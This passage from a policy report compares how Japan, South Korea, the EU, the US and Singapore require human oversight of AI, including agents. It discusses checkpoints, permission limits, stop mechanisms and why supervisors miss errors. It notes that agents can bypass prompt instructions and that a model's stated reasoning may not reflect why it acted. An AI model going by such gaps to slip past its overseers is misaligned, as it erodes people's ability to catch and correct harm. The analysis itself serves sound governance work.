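| In the loop | The agent prepares the refund, an official approves it, the agent pays | The official, if approval comes before payment | The official who approved |
| On the loop | The agent does everything | A monitor, if an alarm comes before the transfer | Those who designed and monitored the process |
| In the lead | An official decides, using the agent's work | The official | The official, or the head of the office |

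A human supervisor's ability to stop an error depends heavily on which step they review. Japan's definition would cover an official who approves the agent's request to open the tax records but never sees the payment, and so could not have stopped the transfer. Even an official who approves the payment may see only a name and an amount, both of which look right. One contributor to the consultation asked the government to distinguish single agents from groups of them. This distinction matters in the tax office because, if one agent collects the records, a second calculates the refund and a third pays it, the official who checks the third agent's work may have no sign that the first opened the wrong file.

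Checking also takes time. If the office pays 2,000 refunds a day and an official needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 100 hours, a full day's work for about a dozen people. Managers could shorten each check to a few seconds, but then the official would be there mainly to take responsibility, which is what worried the working group.

With humans on the loop, a handful of people can watch all 2,000 refunds. They might let the agent pay small sums alone and set an alarm for large sums or recently changed bank accounts. Our mix-up involves an ordinary sum and an old account, so no alarm sounds. If the designers had provided a switch, the person monitoring could halt the agent at any moment, but would have no reason to do so until the second taxpayer complained, after the money had gone. The office can stop the next error of this kind, but it will have to ask for the first payment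 back.

"Human in the lead" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, an official makes each decision and the agent only collects documents and does the sums. The system in this example would not qualify unless the office took away the agent's power to decide and pay. On the loose reading, the head of the office leads by deciding to use an agent for refunds, setting its aims and keeping the right to withdraw it. Almost any system meets that definition, including one that nobody watches, so an office could run the same agent with a human on the loop and advertise it as "human in the lead".

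None of this determines which arrangement a tax office should choose. Shinichi Yamaguchi, another member of Japan's expert panel, said that people readily accept AI for routine administrative processing but want a human to make judgements that shape a person's life, such as those in courts, medicine and staff appraisals. A small refund looks routine, so supervision on the loop may be enough. A refund that a struggling firm needs to pay its staff may call for a human's judgement, even though the agent goes through the same steps.

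### Responsibility for an act that no person performed

People on the loop are supposed to remain responsible for a payment they neither made nor approved. This arrangement is defensible. The people who designed the process let an agent pay refunds and decided how much it could pay alone and what would set off an alarm, and somebody could have halted it. Similarly, the head of a tax office already answers for thousands of letters that staff send out. And if nobody answered for what a machine did, an office could shed its responsibilities by automating them.

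The objection is that these people could not have known. A clerk who confuses two taxpayers can explain the mistake and is partly responsible for it. The agent plans its own steps but bears no responsibility. It may have matched taxpayers by name alone, without being told to, because a search by tax number had failed that morning. The designers didn't foresee this, and the monitor saw only a list of completed payments. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap". He argued that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor sufficiently control.

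The defence treats designing and halting as the powers of one person, which weakens it. In a tax office, a project team would design the process, perhaps with a contractor, and then move on to other work. An employee on the evening shift would do the monitoring. That employee could stop tonight's transfer but would have had no say in whether the team added a day's delay before each payment. Japan's definition assigns both jobs to "humans" without separating them, and the employee on duty could easily get the blame.

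The objection is also limited, because anyone who lets software match people to files can predict that some mix-ups will happen, even if nobody predicted this one. It is fair to ask the designers why the agent could pay immediately and why it didn't have to check a second identifier. After the first complaint, the office can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

People on the loop can answer for the process, and often should, but it is much harder for them to answer for an individual decision, because no official considered it. The second taxpayer will want to know why the money went to somebody else. Japan's government promised in its first plan to keep the basis for decisions transparent when it uses AI in its own work. In this case, it could keep that promise only if the agent had recorded which file it opened and why.

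## Which AI systems must have a human supervisor

A spam filter that hides the wrong email does too little harm to justify paying somebody to check every email. For this reason, governments that require human supervision of AI usually require it only above some threshold of risk. Japan's government accepts the principle but hasn't set a threshold, while South Korea, the European Union and the US federal government each have. Systems above the threshold need a human supervisor and must meet other requirements, such as risk management and record-keeping. Below it, AI law leaves supervision to the organisation, though privacy or discrimination law may still apply.

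Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software scores each application against the job description and ranks all 400. A recruiter reads the top 20, interviews five people and hires one. At five minutes per application, reading 20 takes under two hours, while reading all 400 would take more than 33. A strong candidate with a three-year gap in their CV is ranked 230th, so the recruiter never reads their application, despite having full authority to move them up the list.

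### South Korea's two-step test

In South Korea, a company first checks whether its AI is used in one of the ten areas listed in the AI Basic Act. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026) summarizes them as energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear safety, the use of biometric data in criminal investigation and arrest, assessments such as hiring and loan screening, transport, public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The ranking software falls under hiring, so the company goes on to the second step.

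This step is to determine whether the system is likely to have a significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to endanger them. Both this step and the one before it are in the act's own definition of high-impact AI. The science ministry's guidelines add ways of judging what is "significant", though Andrew Eichen's IAPP commentary on the act presents the whole step as their addition.

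*AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the South Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, summarises an earlier version of the guidelines. Under that version, companies were to weigh the nature of the rights at stake, how much the risk to them is heightened, the system's positive effects, and its social acceptability. The last two are surprising in a test of risk, because a system could harm a few people badly and still stay below the risk threshold by being useful to many others.

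For decisions about individuals, Eichen lists three more questions: whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. In many areas, a system is generally not classed as high-impact if someone with the power to decide examines the AI's output properly and then makes the decision themselves. It is more likely to be high-impact if the reviewer mostly approves the output without examining it properly.

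Human review doesn't keep every AI system out of the high-impact class. For medical devices, the class depends on how the country's Digital Medical Products Act classifies the device, so a manufacturer can't change it by promising that a doctor will check the results.

The better reading is that the ranking software is high-impact, because 380 applicants lost their chance over a score that nobody reviewed. The supplier could argue that the recruiter makes the decision after reading the other 20 files with care, but that is true only of the decision to hire. The supplier's best reply is that an applicant who misses one job can apply for another, which makes the harm partly recoverable. But according to Chambers, the draft decree told the ministry to consider how often a system puts fundamental rights at risk, as well as how severely, and this software turns away 380 people every time an employer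 uses it on a vacancy like this one.

Under the guidelines, companies should make and document the assessment before they deploy a system. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry to confirm the answer, but the ministry's view doesn't bind a court.

### The dispute over South Korea's scope

The ministry opened the draft decree for public comment in November 2025. In response, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would make the country's AI less competitive (Lee, 2025, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, in the newspaper Hankyung).

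The civil society groups' first objection was that the draft added no areas to the list, although the act let the government add them by decree. Their main example was surveillance. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel drew controversy for using robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. The dogs would probably not count as high-impact AI, because the guidelines generally left out surveillance that poses no direct harm to life or physical safety. The critics have a good case, because the act's definition also protects fundamental rights, and a worker can lose privacy without being in physical danger.

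The second objection was about who has duties under the decree. Employers that use AI in hiring, hospitals that use it in diagnosis and banks that use it to assess loans count only as "users", so they don't even have to explain how they use it. The supplier of the ranking software, not the employer that buys it, therefore has to assess whether it is high-impact. That depends partly on how carefully recruiters review the results, and the supplier may not know whether a customer's recruiter reads 20 files or all 400.

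Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, added that the EU bans some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, while South Korea's act bans none. If an intrusive system falls outside South Korea's high-impact class, no stricter category covers it.

Industry's complaint about burden is more persuasive about the test's vagueness than about its breadth. The short list of areas excludes most companies, but a company in one of those areas must still work out whether its system's effects are "significant". A start-up without lawyers may find that difficult, even if the answer turns out to be no. Both sides' complaints can be right, since a test can miss systems that threaten people's rights and also be expensive for companies that pose little danger.

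### The EU's list and its exemptions

The EU classes AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is when the AI has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including recruitment), essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 has since become law, so the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

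A system on the list can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task:

- **Narrow procedural tasks**, such as scheduling interviews or checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as polishing the language of a document that a person has written.
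- **Checking past decisions for patterns**, such as auditing anonymised hiring records for bias, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessments.
- **Preparatory tasks**, such as sorting CVs into a database that recruiters can search.

The boundaries between these tasks are unclear. The European Commission, which supplies most of these hiring examples, calls the CV database a "narrow procedural" task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

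No exemption applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or reliability. The ranking software seems to do this, since it uses a CV to predict how well somebody suits a job.

The software is also high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the hiring decision, which would be true even if a recruiter read all 400 files. The Commission gives the example of a tool that scores applicants and gives recruiters a "top 5" list. It classes the tool as high-risk for this reason, even though recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations.

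The EU test for whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose intended by its developer, or "provider" in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) identify this purpose from the system's instructions, technical documents and advertising. Developers classify their own systems, and national market authorities supervise them. A developer can't avoid the high-risk classification by prohibiting use for hiring in its terms of service if its sales material shows recruiters using the software. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

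### The US test of a "principal basis"

The US federal test covers only the government's own use of AI, so the employer in the example now has to be a federal agency. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the White House budget office, defines high-impact AI by the role of its output. The output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six things:

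- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, one of which includes pre-employment screening. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition, but the Chief AI Officer can reverse that decision at any time. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Vought adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact decision process without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

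In August 2026 the government's personnel office relied on that footnote. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the head of the office, lists four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring.

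Kupor reasons that when an official independently reviews the data behind an AI output, evaluates its logic and then adopts it, the official has supplied the justification for the decision, so the output is no longer a principal basis for it. These are the personnel office's views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

An appendix covers software that ranks job applicants. The agency must presume that this software is high-impact, but Kupor considers that it typically isn't if several conditions hold. An official has to review the whole application package and justify the result from that record, and should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Each score must also trace to the applicant's own answers and to the "crediting plan", the agency's adopted scoring guide for the job. If nobody can trace the scores, the software is probably high-impact even if an official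 certifies the results.

An agency recruiter who reads 20 packages out of 400 seems to fail these conditions, because nobody reviewed the other 380. But Kupor also allows an official to review how a score came about "in summary form", and doesn't say how many files the official must open. An agency might therefore argue that an official who approved the scoring guide and looked over a summary of 400 traceable scores had done enough. That argument would be weak, because a summary of scores is not the whole package. Vought also warns in his memo that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action", as it arguably did with the applicant in 230th place.

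Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried about their effect. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries said that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact. Many agencies had already concluded that AI that doesn't directly make decisions falls outside the definition. Anex-Ries's "most striking example" was the evaluation of job applicants, because a summary or recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

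The table applies the three tests to the same software, with two recruiters who use it differently.

| Test | Recruiter reads the top 20 of 400 | Recruiter reads all 400 and decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Probably high-impact | Generally not high-impact |
| European Union | High-risk | High-risk |
| United States (federal agencies only) | Probably high-impact | Generally not high-impact, if the agency documents why |

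### How promised supervision can remove the duty to supervise

The South Korean and American tests for high-impact AI are partly circular. Both countries require proper supervision of high-impact AI, but an organisation can keep its AI out of that class by promising proper supervision. The duty to supervise properly and the other safeguards for the class then no longer apply. For a US agency, those other safeguards include testing the software before use, assessing its impact and monitoring it afterwards.

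A human reviewer can't replace all of these. Like the loan officer, a recruiter who reads one application at a time can miss a pattern. A test on a few thousand past applications could show that the software marks down everyone with a gap in their CV.

The promise can also become outdated. Suppose that in January an agency's recruiter reads all 400 files, and the agency documents that its software isn't high-impact. In June the agency advertises four jobs at once, 1,600 people apply, and the recruiter starts reading only the top 20 files for each job. The software hasn't changed, but it is probably now high-impact. The agency might not notice, because its duty to monitor covers only systems it has already classified as high-impact. Kupor's model form commits an agency to reassess if its workflow changes or an audit finds that the review isn't working, but agencies don't have to use the form.

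Regulators reply that they test the substance of the review, so an empty promise of human review does not keep a system out of the high-impact class. Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency must be able to show from its records that the official's own judgement justified the decision, and if the official's written reasons only restate the AI's, the use is high-impact. South Korea's guidelines also distinguish real review from a rubber stamp. Kupor keeps some protections even for hiring software that is not high-impact. Agencies must still be able to audit each hiring action, and applicants they find ineligible must be able to ask for reconsideration.

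This is a reasonable answer, and the exemption gives an employer a reason to have somebody read the files carefully, because doing so spares it the other duties. If the recruiter reads all 400 files and decides independently, the applicants have much of the protection the law was meant to give them.

The problem is that the organisation that benefits from the exemption also writes the document that justifies it. In South Korea, it writes the document before the system is in use, so the document can only describe how people intend to work. US agencies must publish a summary of each such decision, so outsiders can read the justification, but they still can't see how many files the recruiter opened.

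The EU mostly avoids the circularity by basing its rules on what the software is for. The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants therefore has the same duties whether its customers are careful or careless. This is the better rule for such software, even though it seems unfair to careful customers. Employers buy ranking software largely so that nobody has to read 400 applications, so a promise that somebody will read them all anyway is hard to believe.

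## What a human supervisor must be able to do

A guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, uses the example of a smart insulin pump. The system reads a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose, which a doctor approves or adjusts before the patient takes it. To supervise it, the doctor has to know where the system tends to go wrong and see information that would reveal a bad dose. The doctor also needs the authority and a practical means to reject that dose, enough time to think, and training on this system. Somebody has to keep records so that the hospital can later find out whether the system or the doctor made a mistake.

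South Korea and the EU have made the supervision of such systems a legal duty. Singapore has published voluntary guidance, aimed at AI agents.

### What each text requires

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lists six kinds of measure for high-impact AI. The fourth is "human management and supervision", which the article doesn't describe further. Article 27 of the Enforcement Decree requires companies to publish the supervisor's name and contact details, for example on their websites, and to keep evidence of their measures for five years. The science ministry may set out further details in a notice, but the Act lets it only recommend that companies follow them. The ministry also gives practical advice in its non-binding guideline on operators' duties.

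The EU's AI Act is more specific. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists five things that the supervisor must be able to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
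- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they are mainly duties of the developer, who must supply a system that makes them possible. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Both articles are needed, because an override button doesn't help if the hospital assigns oversight to someone who isn't allowed to press it.

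Neither article applies yet. The regulation that delayed the EU's high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The insulin pump would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

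The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the May revision of guidance that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, first published in January. It incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents and is most useful on how supervision weakens over time.

| What the supervisor needs | South Korea (Act and decree) | European Union (Articles 14 and 26) | Singapore (voluntary) |
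|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nothing specific | Understands "relevant capacities and limitations" | Expertise in the subject the agent works on |
| Information | A plan for explaining results to users, where technically feasible | Can interpret the output correctly | Short, clear requests that show the risk |
| Authority | A named supervisor | "Necessary" authority, with power to override | Approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions |
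| Means to intervene | Nothing specific | Stop button or similar procedure | A way to take agents offline |
| Time | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Organisations track response times, with no target |
| Training | Nothing specific | "Necessary" training | Common failures and limits of agents |
| Records | Evidence of measures kept for five years | System logs kept for at least six months | Logs of agents' actions, audits of approvals |

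### Knowledge and information

AESIA argues for human oversight using the example of a pump with a faulty sensor. The system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. AESIA would have a doctor check each dose against the patient's blood values, but the system itself collects those values. If the sensor reports a glucose level of 14 when the true level is 7, the proposed dose will look right to any competent doctor. The doctor would need a second source, such as a finger-prick test, or at least a chart that makes a sudden jump easy to see.

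Article 14 has this gap too. A doctor can interpret the system's output correctly, as the third item requires, and still approve a dangerous dose because the input was wrong. The first item, on detecting anomalies, could cover the faulty sensor, but it doesn't require developers to give the supervisor any information from outside the system.

Explanations help with a different kind of error. AESIA wants systems to give explanations in language that suits the reader, with medical detail for a doctor and technical detail for a technician. It also recommends counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the system to give another answer. A doctor who learns that the dose would halve at a slightly lower sensor reading can easily see how much depends on that one sensor.

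With AI agents, the supervisor may get too much information. A log of everything an agent did can run to hundreds of lines, so IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to include the risk of the action or a confidence score. In one of its case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language before running them. In Tencent's example, it tells the engineer that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged.

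An engineer who can't read a command has to trust the explanation of it. If the same model writes both, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted, and wants supervisors to have enough expertise to evaluate the action itself. It cites people who build software by describing it to an AI, without knowing how to program, as an example of supervisors who may lack this expertise.

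### Authority and the criteria for using it

South Korean companies can have an existing employee supervise high-impact AI alongside other work, and they don't have to hire an AI safety specialist. In its guideline, the science ministry focuses on whether the company has clearly defined the authority to intervene immediately when something goes wrong, and the criteria for doing so.

It is sensible to ask for criteria for when a supervisor should intervene. A hospital could require the doctor to step in whenever a proposed dose is 30 per cent above the patient's usual one, or when the sensor and a manual test disagree. The doctor then doesn't have to decide in the moment whether a worry is serious enough to hold up treatment. The EU comes close to this in recital 73 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), where it asks for mechanisms that guide the supervisor on "if, when and how to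 intervene". However, a recital explains the law and creates no duty by itself.

A supervisor may have formal authority to reject a decision but find it hard to use. If a doctor has to justify every rejected dose to a manager but never an approved one, approving is easier, especially at the end of a long shift. IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written reason before a supervisor either approves or rejects a high-risk action, which makes both choices equally troublesome.

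South Korea's requirement to publish the supervisor's name is the easiest of these duties to verify, and it gives patients someone to contact. But a name doesn't show whether that person can overrule anything, since a company could name a junior employee who needs permission to intervene. The decree also sets no minimum number of supervisors, although one person can't monitor a pump that runs day and night.

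### Overriding, stopping and reversing

Article 14 distinguishes between rejecting one output and stopping the whole system, and a supervisor needs both powers. A doctor who doubts one patient's dose should be able to change it without stopping the system for everyone else. If the system starts to confuse patients' records, someone has to stop it entirely, because changing doses one at a time is too slow.

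Stopping an AI system safely can take planning. If a hiring tool stops, recruiters can read the applications themselves, but a patient whose insulin pump stops still needs insulin. AESIA says that every system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and mentions a continuity plan for the organisation to keep the service going. For the pump, the plan might include a supply of injection pens and a nurse who can calculate doses by hand. Without such a plan, a doctor may hesitate to stop the system even when it is plainly faulty.

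South Korea's ministry bases its advice partly on existing Korean and foreign guides. Its table of sources for the supervision duty lists a "safe mode" for when a system is attacked or its performance falls, and an alert that tells the operator about the problem. It also lists regular reassessment of risks after deployment and a mechanism to replace, disengage or deactivate a system that produces unintended results. The alert may be the most valuable of these, because operators need to know something is wrong before they can decide to stop the system.

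People often discover this only after the harm is done, as the tax office did when the second taxpayer complained. By then, it may be too late to use Article 14's power to "reverse" an output. A doctor can't remove insulin from a patient the way an office can restore a database from the previous day's copy.

AESIA accepts this, so it usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. It is less keen on supervision after the fact, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. This advice is sound for insulin, but it makes supervision depend heavily on how much time the doctor has.

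### Time

None of these texts sets a minimum time for each decision or limits how many decisions one person may supervise. The tax office's managers, or a hospital short of doctors, could therefore let each check shrink to a few seconds. Article 14 has no figure that rules this out, so an inspector would have to argue that such oversight was no longer "effective".

The doctor also has to answer in time. A patient about to eat lunch can't wait until the doctor comes out of surgery. The South Korean guideline refers to immediate intervention, but it also states that human supervision doesn't mean a 24-hour watch. Companies may choose constant intervention or intervention only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk. Intervention can be immediate without a 24-hour watch if an alarm wakes a doctor on call, but the decree doesn't set a deadline for the doctor to respond.

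IMDA recommends that organisations track how long supervisors take to review an agent's actions, because a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. It gives no threshold, and a quick approval may just mean that the case was easy. The figures are more useful when a hospital compares them with its own past figures. If a doctor spent 40 seconds reviewing each dose in March and four seconds in June, with similar patients, managers have good reason to ask what changed.

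When nobody answers a request for approval, IMDA suggests that the system deny the action by default. This works well for a payment, where a refusal usually means a delay. Refusing an insulin dose can harm the patient, so the safer default might be the patient's previous dose or an urgent call to another doctor. An organisation has to choose the default before it deploys the system, because nobody will be available to decide at the time.

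### Training and records

AESIA proposes testing whether supervisors pay attention with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The pump might propose a dose that doesn't fit the patient's blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. The hospital can then analyse the responses to see how well its doctors supervise the system.

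AESIA limits this mode to test environments, because a planted error in a working pump could reach a patient. The limit is necessary, but it makes the test easier than the job. Doctors who know they are in a training session will look for mistakes, but they may pay much less attention to the three-hundredth real dose of the week. AESIA also doesn't say how many errors a doctor must catch to pass. It recommends evaluation alongside training, with particular care when the developer releases a new version, since a doctor who has learned the old version's weaknesses may trust the new one in cases where it is wrong.

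Training on a system's particular weaknesses is likely to help more than a general course on AI. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unusual career paths and are less reliable when they have little data on a candidate. A recruiter with this training would have a reason to look for the applicant with a three-year gap in their CV, if the employer allowed time for it.

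The rules on records are the most exact, but a company can follow them and still lack the records needed to investigate a harm. South Korea's five-year rule covers evidence that the company carried out its measures, such as its risk plan and its arrangements for supervision. It doesn't clearly cover what the supervisor did about a particular dose. The EU's rule covers the system's own logs, but the deployer has to keep them for only six months, and a patient may discover the harm later than that.

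AESIA recommends recording, for each decision, both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. This lets a hospital see how often doctors change a proposed dose, and it protects a doctor who was right to reject one. Also recording what was on the doctor's screen and for how long would be better still, because it would help distinguish an approval after two minutes of thought from one after two seconds.

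### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera network that recognises faces, before the deployer acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. According to recital 73, they may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person who operates the system.

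The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a match is easy to check, and the reason for it is clear, since a false match can lead a guard or police officer to stop the wrong person within minutes. The second check's value depends on what "separately" means in practice. If the second person sees the same blurred photograph, the same similarity score and a colleague's approval, the two will tend to make the same mistake. Article 14 doesn't require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second.

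The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police force can't exempt itself. But a wrong match in these settings can deprive people of their liberty, and a national parliament could remove the only safeguard there that sets a minimum number of people to check it.

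### Checkpoints and limits for AI agents

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once an organisation has many of them, and that agents may act too fast for anyone to prevent harm. Its answer is to decide in advance where an agent must stop and wait for approval. It suggests checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
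- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions that users choose themselves**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

These checkpoints are more useful than Japan's three labels for the human role because engineers can implement them in software. The payment rule would have stopped the tax office's agent before it sent a refund to the wrong taxpayer, but an official would still have had to notice the mistake.

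Frequent approval requests also create problems. Tencent's CodeBuddy asks before it runs a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer), but an engineer can avoid dozens of identical questions by making the approval permanent for a command or a whole project. The human approval for a command may therefore be a click made weeks earlier. As a safeguard, Tencent uses software that requires fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, so the human check depends on an automated one.

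IMDA also wants organisations to restrict what an agent can do. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs and, as a rule of thumb, no permissions that its user lacks. IMDA prefers restrictions built into the system over instructions in a prompt, which an agent can bypass or "forget". A supervisor doesn't have to watch for a coding agent changing the payroll database if the agent has no means of writing to it.

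Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, takes this approach with the agent that pays its staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director therefore does much of the supervising before the agent starts, which allows more time to think than watching it work. Errors within the limits could still get through. For example, the maximum total wouldn't catch a small overpayment to one employee if the total stayed below it.

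Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, uses both checkpoints and restrictions for the AI agent in its internal IT support. The company scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets and access requests. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

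Dayos reasons that mistakes in the first group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but a reviewer samples these decisions only every two weeks, and by then somebody may have copied the files. The agent asks for confirmation first, but from the person who made the request, who is unlikely to object. An organisation that sorts actions by reversibility should check whether it can undo the consequences as well as the action.

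### Turning "effective" into something measurable

An inspector can easily check whether a company has published a supervisor's name or kept its logs for six months. Most of the other duties are harder to check because they are worded in terms such as "appropriate", "necessary" and "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the EU rules, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. On a checklist, the hospital would get credit for having a stop button. In an experiment, researchers would show doctors a mixture of good and bad doses and count how many bad ones the doctors failed to catch.

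Leaving the words vague is defensible. Two minutes per decision would be far too long for a routine insulin dose and too short for many job applications. Supervisors could also meet a fixed number by leaving a file open for the required time while they did something else. And a rule written for today's systems might make little sense for the agents of 2028.

But a law could require each deployer to set and justify its own numerical standards: a maximum number of cases per supervisor, a time limit for answering alarms, and the share of planted errors that supervisors must catch. An inspector could then compare the deployer's practice with those standards and question any that looked too lenient. South Korea's guideline moves in this direction by asking for clear intervention criteria, but companies are free to ignore it.

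In the EU, a technical standard may add more detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the European draft, describes requirements and guidance on human oversight for every sector. AESIA had expected human oversight to share a standard with logging and transparency, but it now has its own part. The standard was still a draft in September 2026. Its main audience is organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may affect system design, such as the stop button, more than staffing, such as the number of doctors on duty.

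## Whether human supervisors catch AI errors

Most rules on human oversight assume that the supervisor will notice the AI's errors, but a doctor with an override button, training and the authority to reject a dose may still miss a bad one. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked this assumption against research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that it was mostly wrong. Much of the present debate starts from that article.

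### Green's two objections

Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned contested American tools that score defendants or families for risk. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input but don't define the word precisely.

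The first objection is that people can't reliably do what these documents ask. An official who approves every machine recommendation is enough to get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions, and officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

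Green's second objection is that a human supervisor makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and then takes the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. Their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but they hadn't chosen the system.

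Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. They would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, and show by experiment that people can supervise it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers could run these experiments first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

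When Green wrote, no policy required tests of people and algorithms working together. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted since then, calls for supervisors to stay aware of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to measure whether this helps them catch more errors. Research has moved faster than the law, with newer experiments covering professionals, chatbots and AI agents, as well as the risk scores that worried Green.

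### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a large experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people, the "applicants", add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well each applicant had done. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

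Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

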